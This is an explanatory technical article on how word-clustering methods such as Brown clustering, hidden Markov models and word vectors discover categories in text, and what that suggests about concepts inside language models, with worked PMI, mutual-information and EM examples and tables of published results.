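# What word clusters, topic models and word vectors teach about the concepts language models learn

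## Co-occurrence, latent classes and features: the ideas needed

Class induction is the task of finding categories in unlabelled data. By the mid-2010s researchers had several methods that do this for text, including Brown clustering, hidden Markov models, latent Dirichlet allocation and word vectors. More recently, they have used sparse autoencoders to break up the numbers a language model computes internally into features that people can often name. These methods differ in what they count, what they assume and what form their results take. If they still find the same categories, the categories probably come from the text itself, and later models that learn from similar text should contain them too. If each method finds different categories, later models may not contain them, and researchers may have to interpret each new model from scratch.

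Both expectations have decent support. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the twelve months form a circle both in simple word vectors and inside large language models, which suggests that the text is the common cause. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that interpretability, unlike physics, has no fixed object of study. Language models go out of date, and a result about one need not hold for a successor with different data or a different architecture.

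### The distributional hypothesis

Most class induction on text rests on the distributional hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces it to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Harris compared the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same contexts, near words such as "eye" and "examined", while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. So someone with enough text could group "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and place "lawyer" further off without knowing what any of these words means.

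In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) find that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks usually cite together, had quite different theories. Harris wanted to describe language from the arrangement of its elements alone. Firth's famous remark about knowing a word by its company concerned only one of several kinds of meaning, and he counted the people and objects present when somebody spoke as part of a word's context. Class induction follows Harris because a program given only text has only the arrangement of words to work from. Harris did see that words can share surroundings without sharing a meaning. For example, "pole" and "Pole" can both follow "bump into a", but the first phrase describes a minor accident and the second a chance meeting.

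The choice of what counts as a context also affects which words a method links. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) distinguishes words that occur together, such as "hermetically" and "sealed", from words that can replace each other in a sentence, such as "hungry" and "thirsty". A method that records which words share a stretch of text will link the first pair, while one that compares words by their neighbours will link the second. Two methods can therefore produce different categories that both accurately reflect the text, so disagreement alone does not show that the categories are artefacts.

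### Types, tokens and counts

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The wolf saw the sheep" has five word tokens but only four types. The word "bank" is a single type, but some of its tokens concern money and others concern rivers. A method that gives each type one category must treat all these tokens alike, but a method that categorises tokens can separate them. In work on language models, "token" now usually means one of the pieces, often shorter than a word, into which software cuts the text (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Words and Tokens*).

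Co-occurrence statistics are counts of how often words appear next to or near each other. To collect them, a researcher picks a window, say four words to the left and four to the right, and goes through the text adding one to a table each time a context word falls inside the window around a target word. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives counts from Wikipedia, shown here with one column for each target word:

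| | cherry | strawberry | digital | information | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 442 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 512 |
| sugar | 25 | 19 | 4 | 13 | 61 |
| computer | 2 | 0 | 1,670 | 3,325 | 4,997 |
| data | 8 | 0 | 1,683 | 3,982 | 5,673 |
| result | 9 | 1 | 85 | 378 | 473 |
| total | 486 | 80 | 3,447 | 7,703 | 11,716 |

Even this scrap of data contains two classes: the columns for the fruits resemble each other, and so do the columns for "digital" and "information". Raw counts can mislead, though, because frequent words co-occur with almost everything. "Information" appears near "data" nine times as often as "cherry" appears near "pie", yet the tie between "cherry" and "pie" is surely the closer one. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if they were independent:

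PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of target w and context c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that include each word. The textbook's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* works through the table as if it were the whole language. "Cherry" with "pie" makes up 442 of the 11,716 pairs, a share of 0.0377. "Cherry" has a share of 0.0415 and "pie" a share of 0.0437, so if the two were independent, they would co-occur in 0.0415 × 0.0437 = 0.0018 of pairs. The actual share is 20.8 times as large, and the PMI is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 4.38. "Information" and "data" have a PMI of only 0.09 because they co-occur barely more often than they would by chance.

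PMI has weaknesses that can carry over to anything built on it. Very rare words tend to get very high values. Negative values, for pairs that co-occur less often than expected by chance, are unreliable without an enormous corpus. For example, if two words each have a probability of one in a million, by chance they would co-occur once in a trillion pairs, and it is hard to show that the true rate is lower. Researchers therefore often replace negative values with zero.

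### Latent variables

Co-occurrence counts show which words appear together but not why. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as a class or a topic, that a model assumes to explain the observed words. Suppose half of all passages are about baking and half are about computing. "Cherry" occurs in 10% of the baking passages and "pie" in 20%, and neither occurs in the computing passages. Suppose also that the two words occur independently within the baking passages, so 2% of those passages contain both. Over the whole collection, "cherry" then occurs in 5% of passages, "pie" in 10%, and both in 1%, which is twice the 0.5% expected if they were independent across the collection. Their PMI is therefore log₂ 2 = 1, and the hidden topic accounts for all of it.

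Methods with latent variables reverse this reasoning. They start from the words and search for hidden classes, and probabilities for each class, that would make those words likely. The hidden variable can also be continuous. Karkada and colleagues use the time of year, which affects the counts of many words besides the names of the months.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes the two main parts of a layer as attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. An activation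 is the vector the model computes for a given token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary entry by how well its stored vector lines up with the final activation, and turns the scores into probabilities. Because attention mixes in the context, the activation for "bank" can differ between a sentence about loans and one about rivers.

Most neurons, the single units of a feed-forward network, are hard to interpret individually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a readable neuron, whose value is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which moves the output towards or away from blue things when turned up or down. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues (2023), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and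 Korean text. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a direction across many neurons, nearly at right angles to the others. Liu, Lin and Sun (2020), in *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing*, credit Geoffrey Hinton with proposing the general idea in 1984, that a network spreads each entity over many units and uses each unit for many entities. Superposition may not explain every neuron that seems to respond to unrelated concepts, however. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at neurons that are active for both senses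 of words like "bank", and finds that most of them respond to the word form. On that account, some apparent mixtures of unrelated concepts again reflect the difference between types and tokens.

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. The strong version applies to every feature a network uses, and the weak version only to some.

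Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version and complain that the weak one is too loose to refute. They also describe an experiment in which the result depended heavily on which feature the researchers looked for. Nanda and colleagues took a model trained on records of Othello games and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation along a direction. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the colours might well have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

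Two studies that report a direction for the same concept may not be confirming each other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. A vector added to an activation to change the output and a vector used to read a property from the activation are both stored as lists of numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change.

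### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if the data and the objective together determine a single answer. When a model is not identifiable, several answers fit equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help us choose between them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that renumbering the hidden classes never changes a model's predictions. A model with ten classes has 10!, or more than three million, equivalent numberings, so class 3 in one run may be class 8 in another. Other cases are harder to spot. They cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations, which has 14 adjustable numbers. Its predictions vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many settings give the same predictions. Comparing the number of adjustable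 numbers with the 15 independent ways the observations can vary would not reveal this, because 14 is less than 15.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that often share one name. The first is that training produces the same representations on every run, and the second is that the representations match the hidden factors behind the data. A method with a consistent bias could have the first without the second, returning the same wrong categories every time. In theory, GPT-type models trained perfectly on infinite data have the same vectors just before the output on every run, apart from an unknown linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch. Real training is never perfect, though, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two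 models with nearly the same predictions but highly dissimilar representations.

### Four kinds of variation

A researcher who has found a category of weekdays in one model may want to know whether it persists under other conditions. The category can stay the same when the random seed, the number of categories allowed, the architecture, or the model's size or training data changes.

The seed sets the random starting point of a training run. A category that disappears when the seed changes was probably an accident of one run. Changing the seed is the least demanding test, though, because a category that survives it may still be a product of the method.

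The number of categories allowed is the number of classes in a clustering, topics in a topic model or features in a sparse autoencoder. Someone usually has to choose this number, and Allman and colleagues assume throughout that it is known. If more categories are allowed, a category containing the days of the week might split into Monday to Friday and the weekend. Whether the old category has survived then depends on the matching rule. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a permissive rule. Its definition of identifiability allows another set of features either to match the original set, up to order and scale, or to split the original features more finely.

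Comparing different architectures is a more demanding test than comparing two runs of the same program, because any structure they share is harder to attribute to the architecture. Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a circle both in a transformer and in simple word vectors, which have no layers or attention.

Model size and training data tend to change together from one generation to the next, so their effects are hard to separate. A category could disappear because a larger model makes finer distinctions, or because the new training text no longer has the statistics that produced the category.

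The sections below treat these four kinds of variation separately, because a category can reappear with every seed and still break up when the number of categories doubles.

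## Brown clustering: one class for each word

Brown clustering assigns each word type in a vocabulary to exactly one class, using only counts of which words appear next to each other. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues introduced the method at IBM in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (1992) to predict words for speech recognition and similar tasks. A speech recogniser often has to choose between strings of words that sound alike, and it chooses better with an estimate of how likely each string is in English.

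The usual way to get such an estimate was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two. But most sequences are rare. The IBM text contained 365,893,263 words and had a vocabulary of 260,741, which allows 68 billion different bigrams. Only 14.5 million of these occurred, 8 million of them just once. Brown and colleagues estimated that about one in seven trigrams in a new text would be missing from their sample. Classes help because words like "Thursday" and "Friday" have similar, though not identical, neighbours. If a model treats the two as one class, its counts for "Friday" also help it predict "Thursday".

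### The class bigram model

In a class bigram model, the previous word affects the next one only through its class:

P(w_i | w_{i−1}) = P(w_i | c_i) × P(c_i | c_{i−1})

Here c_i is the class of word w_i. The probability of "Friday" after "on" is the probability that a word from the weekday class follows a word from the class of "on", multiplied by the share of weekday tokens that are "Friday". An ordinary bigram model for the IBM vocabulary has 68 billion parameters, while the class model with 1,000 classes has about 1.26 million.

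Once each word has a class, simple counting gives all the probabilities. So the only thing left to choose is the partition, meaning which word goes in which class, and the best partition is the one that makes the training text most probable. Let L be the logarithm of the text's probability divided by the number of words. Each bigram contributes to L in proportion to how often it occurs:

L = Σ P(w₁, w₂) log [ P(c₂ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂) ]

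Dividing and multiplying by P(c₂) inside the logarithm splits this into two sums:

L = Σ P(w₁, w₂) log [ P(c₂ | c₁) / P(c₂) ] + Σ P(w₁, w₂) log [ P(w₂ | c₂) × P(c₂) ]

In the right-hand sum, P(w₂ | c₂) × P(c₂) equals P(w₂), the frequency of the word, because each word has only one class. The sum becomes Σ P(w) log P(w), which is −H(w). Here H(w) is the entropy of the vocabulary, the average uncertainty about a word when only the word frequencies are known. The simplification would fail if a word could belong to several classes.

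In the left-hand sum, the words matter only through their classes, so all bigrams with the same pair of classes can go together. The ratio P(c₂ | c₁) / P(c₂) equals P(c₁, c₂) / (P(c₁) × P(c₂)), and its logarithm is the PMI of the two classes. The sum is therefore the average PMI over all adjacent pairs in the text. This average is the mutual information of adjacent classes, I(c₁, c₂), and the result is:

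L → I(c₁, c₂) − H(w)

The arrow means that this holds exactly only in the limit of a very long text, because the first word has no predecessor and the last has no successor. H(w) is the same for every partition, so the best partition is the one with the highest mutual information between adjacent classes. Merging two classes can never increase mutual information, so every word would get its own class if the user didn't set the number of classes in advance.

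### Merging words into classes

Brown and colleagues knew of no practical way to find the best partition, or even to confirm that a given partition is the best. They used a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

1. Put every word in a class of its own.
2. For each pair of classes, calculate how much mutual information a merge would lose.
3. Merge the pair with the smallest loss, and repeat until the chosen number of classes remains.
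4. Go through the vocabulary and move each word to the class that gives the highest mutual information, until no single move helps.

The last step can repair some bad early merges. Moving two or more words at once might improve the classes further, but there are too many combinations to try.

A small example illustrates the mutual information that the algorithm tries to maximize. Suppose a language has eight equally likely bigrams: "the cat", "the dog", "a cat", "a dog", "cat sleeps", "cat runs", "dog sleeps" and "dog runs". Each of "the", "a", "cat" and "dog" comes first in a quarter of cases, and each of "cat", "dog", "sleeps" and "runs" comes second in a quarter. If the two positions were independent, each of these bigrams would have probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The actual probability is 1/8, twice as high, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

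Merging "cat" with "dog" gives a class that comes first in half of all bigrams and second in the other half. "The" followed by this class has probability 1/4, against 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 by chance, so the ratio is still 2. The same is true of the other three pairs, so the merge loses 0 bits. Merging "the" with "cat" instead gives a class that comes first in half of all bigrams. Each of the four bigrams that start with it has probability 1/8, the same as by chance (1/2 × 1/4), so these four contribute nothing. The other four contribute 1/8 of a bit each, so the mutual information falls by 0.5 bits to 0.5. "Cat" and "dog" have the same neighbours, so a model can predict the next word just as well without distinguishing them. If it doesn't distinguish "the" from "cat", it can't predict whether a noun or a verb comes next.

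Merging "the" with "sleeps" also loses 0 bits in this example, because nothing comes before "the" or after "sleeps" in the eight bigrams. If the bigrams instead came from three-word sentences, and the full stops between sentences counted as words, merging "the" with "sleeps" would lose half a bit, while merging "cat" with "dog" would still lose nothing. In *Tune Your Brown Clustering, Please*, Derczynski, Chester and Bøgh (2015) put a marker after every tweet in their data, which helped in a similar way. The marker stopped the last word of one tweet from forming a bigram with the first word of the next, and it recorded which words tend to begin or end a message.

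The number of operations in the naive calculation grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size, reaching about 3 × 10¹⁸ for 5,000 words. By storing intermediate results and updating only the ones that a merge changes, Brown and colleagues reduced this to the third power, or about 10¹¹ operations. That was still too slow for vocabularies much larger than 5,000 words, so for the full 260,741 words they gave each of the 1,000 most frequent words its own class, added the next most frequent word as class 1,001, merged the best pair, and repeated the last two steps until every word had a class.

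If the merging continues past the chosen number of classes until only one remains, the order of the merges forms a binary tree with the words as its leaves. In a tree built from the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of office letters, one branch held "day", "year", "week", "month", "quarter" and "half". Another held "people", "customers", "individuals", "employees" and "students". Writing 0 for each left turn and 1 for each right turn gives every class an address. The first four digits identify one of at most 16 broad classes, and more digits identify narrower ones.

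These nested categories are partly a product of the method, since a tree made by merging is nested whatever the text contains. Cutting the tree at a fixed depth can also group words badly. *Generalised Brown Clustering and Roll-Up Feature Generation* (Derczynski and Chester, 2016) compared two ways of getting 16 classes from the same tree. Cutting after four digits kept 0.67 bits of mutual information, while stopping the merging when 16 classes remained kept 0.83. Sparse autoencoders also produce broad and narrow versions of a category, but no merging rule forces the narrow version to fit inside the broad one.

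### The classes found in 1992

Brown and colleagues printed some classes that they found particularly interesting and some that they drew at random. These are a few of each, with some members left out:

| Picked as interesting | Drawn at random |
|---|---|
| Friday, Monday, Thursday, Wednesday, weekends, Sundays | ask, remind, instruct, urge, congratulate, warn |
| June, March, July, April, January, December | court, judge, jury, slam, magistrate, larceny |
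| that, tha, theat | Minister, mover, Sydneys, Minster, Miniter |
| feet, miles, pounds, degrees, bytes | industry, producers, fishery, Arabia, addiction |

The classes for the months and the days of the week are impressive for a program that had only bigram counts. So is the class that groups "that" with its misspellings "tha" and "theat". The randomly selected classes are messier, but they often make some sense. "Jury", "slam" and "larceny" probably share a class because all three follow "grand", and "Minister" and "mover" because both follow "prime". "Minster" and "Miniter" look like typing errors for "Minister", so this class also seems to group a word with its misspellings. A class can therefore reflect the text accurately without matching any concept a person would name.

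Even the tidy classes were less tidy than the printed examples suggest. The average class had 260 members, but the paper shows at most the ten most frequent, and only words that occurred at least ten times. Anyone who judged the method by these selected examples alone would overrate it.

The team also measured how well the classes predict text, using perplexity. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each word, so lower is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 244 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 244. On a separate million-word sample of English, a trigram model using words had a perplexity of 244. A trigram model using the 1,000 classes did worse, at 271, but needed only about a third of the storage. Combining the two gave 236. The classes therefore added some information about sequences too rare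 to count reliably.

### Neighbouring words and distant words

In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues changed the context to a window of 1,001 words centred on each word, leaving out the word itself and the two on either side. They counted which words occurred in the remaining 996 positions and built classes much as before. Leaving out the middle keeps fixed phrases from dominating the result. In records of the Canadian parliament, for example, "Humpty Dumpty" had a PMI of 22.5 bits, which means that the pair occurred about six million times as often as chance would predict. The PMI is so high because the two words form a fixed phrase, which reveals little about the topic of the surrounding text.

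The wide window gave quite different classes. One contained "attorney", "counsel", "trial", "court" and "judge", and another "school", "classroom", "teaching", "grade" and "math". When only adjacent words were used, "lawyer" was in a class with "man", "woman", "boy", "doctor" and "farmer", since all of these can fill the same place in a sentence. Similarly, using adjacent words grouped "running" with "moving" and "playing", which have the same grammatical form, while using the wide window grouped "perform" with "performed" and "performance", which have the same subject matter.

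Changing one setting was enough to move from one side of Sahlgren's distinction to the other. A researcher who looked for the courtroom class among the adjacent-word classes would not find it, and could wrongly conclude that word counts do not contain it.

### How much the search affects the classes

Brown clustering has no random seed, but the same counts can give different classes. Ciosici (2015), in *Improving Quality of Hierarchical Clustering for Large Data Series*, showed this with two toy texts that contain the same sentences in a different order. "Dog", "likes" and "Alice" each occur twice, and the 1992 paper does not specify which of several equally frequent words the shortcut should add first. In the programs that Ciosici tested, the order of the sentences determined which word was added first. This changed the final classes, whose mutual information ranged from 1.1218 to 1.1411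 bits. Such ties are common in large vocabularies, which contain thousands of equally frequent rare words.

The shortcut also limits the search. Lee (1997), in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, suspected that it misses good classes and that this might explain why perplexity fell only from 244 to 236. Lee did not test this, but later results support it. In the original shortcut, asking for 160 classes also limits the program to comparing 161 candidates at a time. Derczynski and Chester separated the two settings and had the program consider 2,560 candidates at a time before merging down to 160 classes. They then used the classes to recognise names of people, places and organisations in news text. The wider search raised the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right, from 23.93 to 42.94 out of 100. With 1,000 classes,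 the score rose only from 46.47 to 48.23. Much of the weakness of the coarse classes therefore came from the limited search.

But higher mutual information does not always mean more useful classes. Ciosici wrote a version of the algorithm that handles ties consistently, and it matched or beat the original on mutual information in all six comparisons. Yet in four of the six, the classes with the highest mutual information were not the best at predicting the class of the next word in a new text. The training texts had only 10,000 to 50,000 words, so some of the extra mutual information may have come from chance patterns in those texts. The derivation above applies only to the probability of the training text.

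The number of classes also matters, and there is no theoretical rule for choosing it. Too few classes force unrelated words together, while too many separate similar words. Derczynski and colleagues found that nearly every published use had 800 or 1,000 classes, and that this default was not the best choice in any case they examined. The best number depended on the task as well as the text. With classes built from 8 million tokens of tweets, name recognition was best at 5,120 classes, with an F1 score of 51.1 against 48.4 for 1,000. Part-of-speech tagging was best at 640, with 80.0% accuracy against 76.9%.

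They also report that the trees "vary almost chaotically across text types and corpus sizes". The same categories may still recur, because a tight group such as the weekdays can stay together while the tree around it changes a great deal. Their experiments would not reveal this, since they measured how useful the classes were for tagging.

### Comparison with other word representations

Other methods can produce classes that are as useful as Brown clusters but different from them. In *Computing Word Classes Using Spectral Clustering*, Levi, Herman and Rappoport (2018) described each of about 12,000 words by how often it appears near 5,000 common words. They measured how similar each pair of descriptions was, then used the main patterns in the resulting table to form 250 classes. For semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, these classes and 250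 Brown clusters gave F1 scores 0.003 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Each set still captured some information that the other missed, so similar scores are weak evidence that two methods have found the same categories.

The same caution applies to an early comparison with neural networks. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, trained a neural network on Wikipedia and Reuters text, which gave them an embedding for each word. They built 1,000 Brown clusters from the same text and gave each representation in turn to networks that label words. The Brown version received the first 4, 6, 10 and 20 digits of each word's address in the tree. The table gives accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and F1 scores for the other tasks:

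| Task | Embeddings, adjusted for the task | Embeddings, fixed | Brown clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.29 | 97.10 | 96.92 |
| Chunking (finding short phrases) | 94.32 | 94.45 | 94.35 |
| Name recognition | 89.59 | 88.79 | 87.15 |
| Semantic role labelling | 76.06 | 72.24 | 72.09 |

The embeddings did clearly better on name recognition, and on semantic role labelling when training could adjust them. On the other tasks the differences were tiny. With a simpler, linear network, Brown clusters scored higher on chunking, at 94.20 against 93.51. These are strikingly close results for a 19-year-old method based on bigram counts. The extra inputs may have hidden some of the difference, though. For example, the chunking network also received part-of-speech tags, which already contain much of the information a grammatical word class could add.

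### Words with more than one use

"Fawn" can be an animal or a verb, but Brown clustering gives it only one class, based on the combined neighbours of both uses. Lee describes a method that instead gives each word a degree of membership in every class. In one test, it grouped the 64 nouns that most often appeared as the object of "fire" in a year of news reports. It first separated weapons from employees, then split the weapons into things that shoot and the projectiles they fire. "Rocket" was close to both weapon classes, and the method could give it a high degree of membership in each. But these degrees are the same for every occurrence of "rocket", so they don't show which use a particular sentence contains.

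## Hidden Markov models: one class for each occurrence of a word

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns a class to each word token, so it can put the two uses of "fawn" in different classes. The classes are the model's hidden states. At each position in a text, the model picks a state with a probability that depends only on the previous state, and then picks a word with a probability that depends only on the current state. If x_t is the word at position t and z_t is its state, then P(z_t | z_{t−1}) is a transition probability and P(x_t | z_t) is an emission probability. The probability of a text together with its states is the product of these terms over all positions:

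P(x, z) = Π P(z_t | z_{t−1}) × P(x_t | z_t)

The class bigram model behind Brown clustering has the same two factors, but it assigns each word to only one class. In an HMM, several states can produce the same word, so the probability of a sentence is a sum over every possible sequence of states. With 50 states, a 20-word sentence has 50²⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁴.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

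If we knew the state of each token, we could estimate the probabilities by counting, but the states are hidden. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts from random probabilities, uses them to work out how likely each state is for each token, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats these two steps.

For example, a model with four states, labelled D, P, N and V, might be given the phrases "the fish" and "they fish". The labels are for the reader, since the program only numbers the states. Under the model's current probabilities, "the" certainly comes from D and "they" from P. After D, the next state is N with probability 0.9 and V with probability 0.1, and after P these probabilities are swapped. N emits "fish" with probability 0.02, and V emits it with probability 0.01. A phrase is as likely to end after N as after V.

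The expectation step calculates the probability of each state for each token. In "the fish", N gets 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and V gets 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.95 for N and 0.05 for V. In "they fish", the same calculation gives 0.18 for N and 0.82 for V. The model uses the preceding word to separate two uses of the same word type.

In longer sentences, the words that follow a token also affect its state. The forward-backward algorithm calculates α_i(t), the probability of the words up to position t together with state i at that position, and β_i(t), the probability of the remaining words given that state. Then:

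P(z_t = i | x) = α_i(t) β_i(t) / Σ_j α_j(t) β_j(t)

The number of steps is roughly the length of the sentence times the square of the number of states, so 20 words and 50 states take about 50,000 steps instead of 10³⁴.

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. If E[n] is an expected count, y is a state and y′ is the state after it, the new probabilities are:

P(x | y) = E[n(x, y)] / E[n(y)]

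P(y′ | y) = E[n(y, y′)] / E[n(y)]

The two tokens of "fish" add 0.95 + 0.18 = 1.13 to the count for N and 0.87 to the count for V. If "fish" occurs nowhere else, and N and V have 40 and 30 expected tokens in the whole text, the new probability of emitting "fish" is 0.028 for N and 0.029 for V, which for V is nearly triple its value one round earlier.

A round of EM never makes the text less probable. But EM only reaches a local maximum, a setting that no small change improves, and different random starts can lead to different maxima.

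### Scoring classes that have no names

Researchers have mostly tested HMMs on part-of-speech induction, the task of finding classes such as nouns and verbs in untagged text. They compare the HMM's states with tags that people assigned to the same text. The states have no names, so the comparison needs a rule for matching them with tags.

Suppose ten tokens consist of six nouns and four verbs, and a model puts three nouns in state 1, the other three in state 2 and all the verbs in state 3. Many-to-one accuracy gives each state its most common tag and measures the percentage of tokens that are then correct, which is 100% here. One-to-one accuracy lets each tag go to only one state, so either state 1 or state 2 gets no tag. Its three nouns count as wrong, and the score is 70%.

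V-measure uses entropy instead of matching. Let C stand for the classes and T for the tags. H(T | C) is the uncertainty about a token's tag that remains once its class is known, and H(C | T) is the reverse. The measure combines homogeneity, h, which is high if each class contains only one tag, with completeness, c, which is high if each tag falls in only one class:

h = 1 − H(T | C) / H(T)

c = 1 − H(C | T) / H(C)

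V = 2hc / (h + c)

In the example, h is 1 because each state corresponds to only one tag. Knowing that a token is a noun leaves one bit of uncertainty between states 1 and 2, so H(C | T) is 0.6 bits. H(C) is 1.57 bits, so c is 0.62 and V is 0.76.

Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, examined how these scores change with the number of classes, using Brown clusters of *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 human tags. Many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85% at 200 classes, and it reaches 100% if every token has its own class, even though such classes are useless. One-to-one accuracy peaked at about 25 to 30 classes, well below the 45 human tags. V-measure was more stable, but it is still 35 out of 100 when every token has its own class.

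### Why the fitted states differ from parts of speech

Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, fitted HMMs to the same *Wall Street Journal* text. Each EM result is an average over 10 random starts with 1,000 rounds each, and a single run took about two and a half days. Johnson also tried two Bayesian methods, which start with a preference for some probabilities over others:

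| Method | States | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 50 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| EM | 25 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| EM | 10 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Variational Bayes, sparse prior | 50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gibbs sampling, sparse prior | 50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The gap between 0.40 and 0.62 arises because EM gave each state a roughly equal share of the tokens, while the human tags are very uneven, with six of them covering over 55% of the text. Several states therefore had to share a common tag such as singular noun. Many-to-one accuracy allows this, but one-to-one accuracy counts all but one of those states as wrong.

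A sparse prior favours states that emit few different words. Variational Bayes applies it with a small change to the maximisation step:

P(x | y) = f(E[n(x, y)] + α) / f(E[n(y)] + mα)

Here α sets the strength of the prior, m is the number of word types, and f subtracts about 0.5 from large values and shrinks small ones by a much larger proportion. With α at 0.1, an expected count of 100 becomes 99.6, but a count of 0.4 becomes 0.14. The *Wall Street Journal* text has about 49,000 word types, so mα adds 4,900 to the denominator. That hardly affects a state with 100,000 tokens, but it cuts the emission probabilities of a state with 1,000 tokens to about a sixth. Small states lose their tokens to large ones, and some of the 50 end up empty. An α of 0.0001 adds only 5 to the denominator, which is probably why it made so little difference, with scores of 0.42 and 0.60.

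Using 25 states from the start worked almost as well as the prior and took a quarter of the computing time. Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the state of each token at random, had the worst one-to-one accuracy. But its fit was still improving after 50,000 rounds, so its score may be low because the search hadn't finished.

Depending on the random start, one-to-one accuracy for EM with 50 states ranged from 0.38 to 0.45 across the ten runs, a spread as large as the average gain from the prior. Variational Bayes was just as sensitive to its starting point, although Johnson had hoped that the prior would lead different runs to a common solution. The instability could be greater than these scores suggest, because runs with similar scores can still produce different classes.

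A better fit to the text did not reliably mean a better match with the tags, either. During training, the probability of the text kept rising, but accuracy often fell after the first few rounds and recovered only after about 100. The 25-state models also had higher one-to-one accuracy than the 50-state models, even though a 50-state model can always fit the text at least as well by leaving 25 states unused. EM adjusts the states to make the words more probable, and that objective does not include matching parts of speech.

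### Older and newer methods compared

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues ran seven systems on the *Wall Street Journal* text, asking for 45 classes wherever a system allowed it. These are the run times, with scores out of 100:

| System | Run time | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clustering (1992) | 10 minutes | 67.8 | 50.1 | 63.0 |
| Clark's clustering with word forms (2003) | 40 minutes | 71.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
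| Chinese Whispers, a graph method (2006) | 10 minutes | – | – | – |
| Bayesian HMM, Gibbs sampling (2007) | 4 hours | 63.2 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| Bayesian HMM, variational Bayes (2007) | 10 hours | 50.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| HMM with a sparsity constraint (2009) | 10 hours on 16 cores | 62.4 | 43.2 | 54.8 |
| HMM with word-form features (2010) | 40 hours on 16 cores | 73.9 | 53.3 | 67.7 |

Chinese Whispers determines the number of classes itself and produced 568, so its accuracies are not comparable with those of the other methods. Its V-measure was middling.

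Brown clustering beat three newer HMMs on every measure, although it gives each word only one class and an HMM with the same number of states could reproduce any set of Brown clusters exactly. The restriction to one class per word seems to help, perhaps because most words have one dominant part of speech and the restriction rules out many bad solutions. The two best systems were the only ones that also used the form of words, such as the ending "-ing". One of them, Clark's method, is otherwise much like Brown clustering, so spelling probably raised its scores.

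The other eight corpora were versions of George Orwell's *1984*, including the English original. Clark's method did best on these, but every system did worse on the other languages than on English. Clark's V-measure fell from 61 for English to 46 for Estonian, and Brown clustering's fell from 57 to 41. Researchers had developed most of the systems on *Wall Street Journal* text, so methods tuned on one language may not carry over fully to others.

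### The human tags as a standard

All these scores assume that the human tags are the right answer. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no tags. It collects words that occur between the same two neighbours, such as "blue" and "red" in "the ___ ball", and checks whether a system puts them in the same class. A tagger trained on human-tagged text agreed with the human tags on 98% of tokens, but its classes scored lower on this measure than the Brown clusters did. By this measure, then, words with the same human tag were less interchangeable than words in the same Brown cluster.

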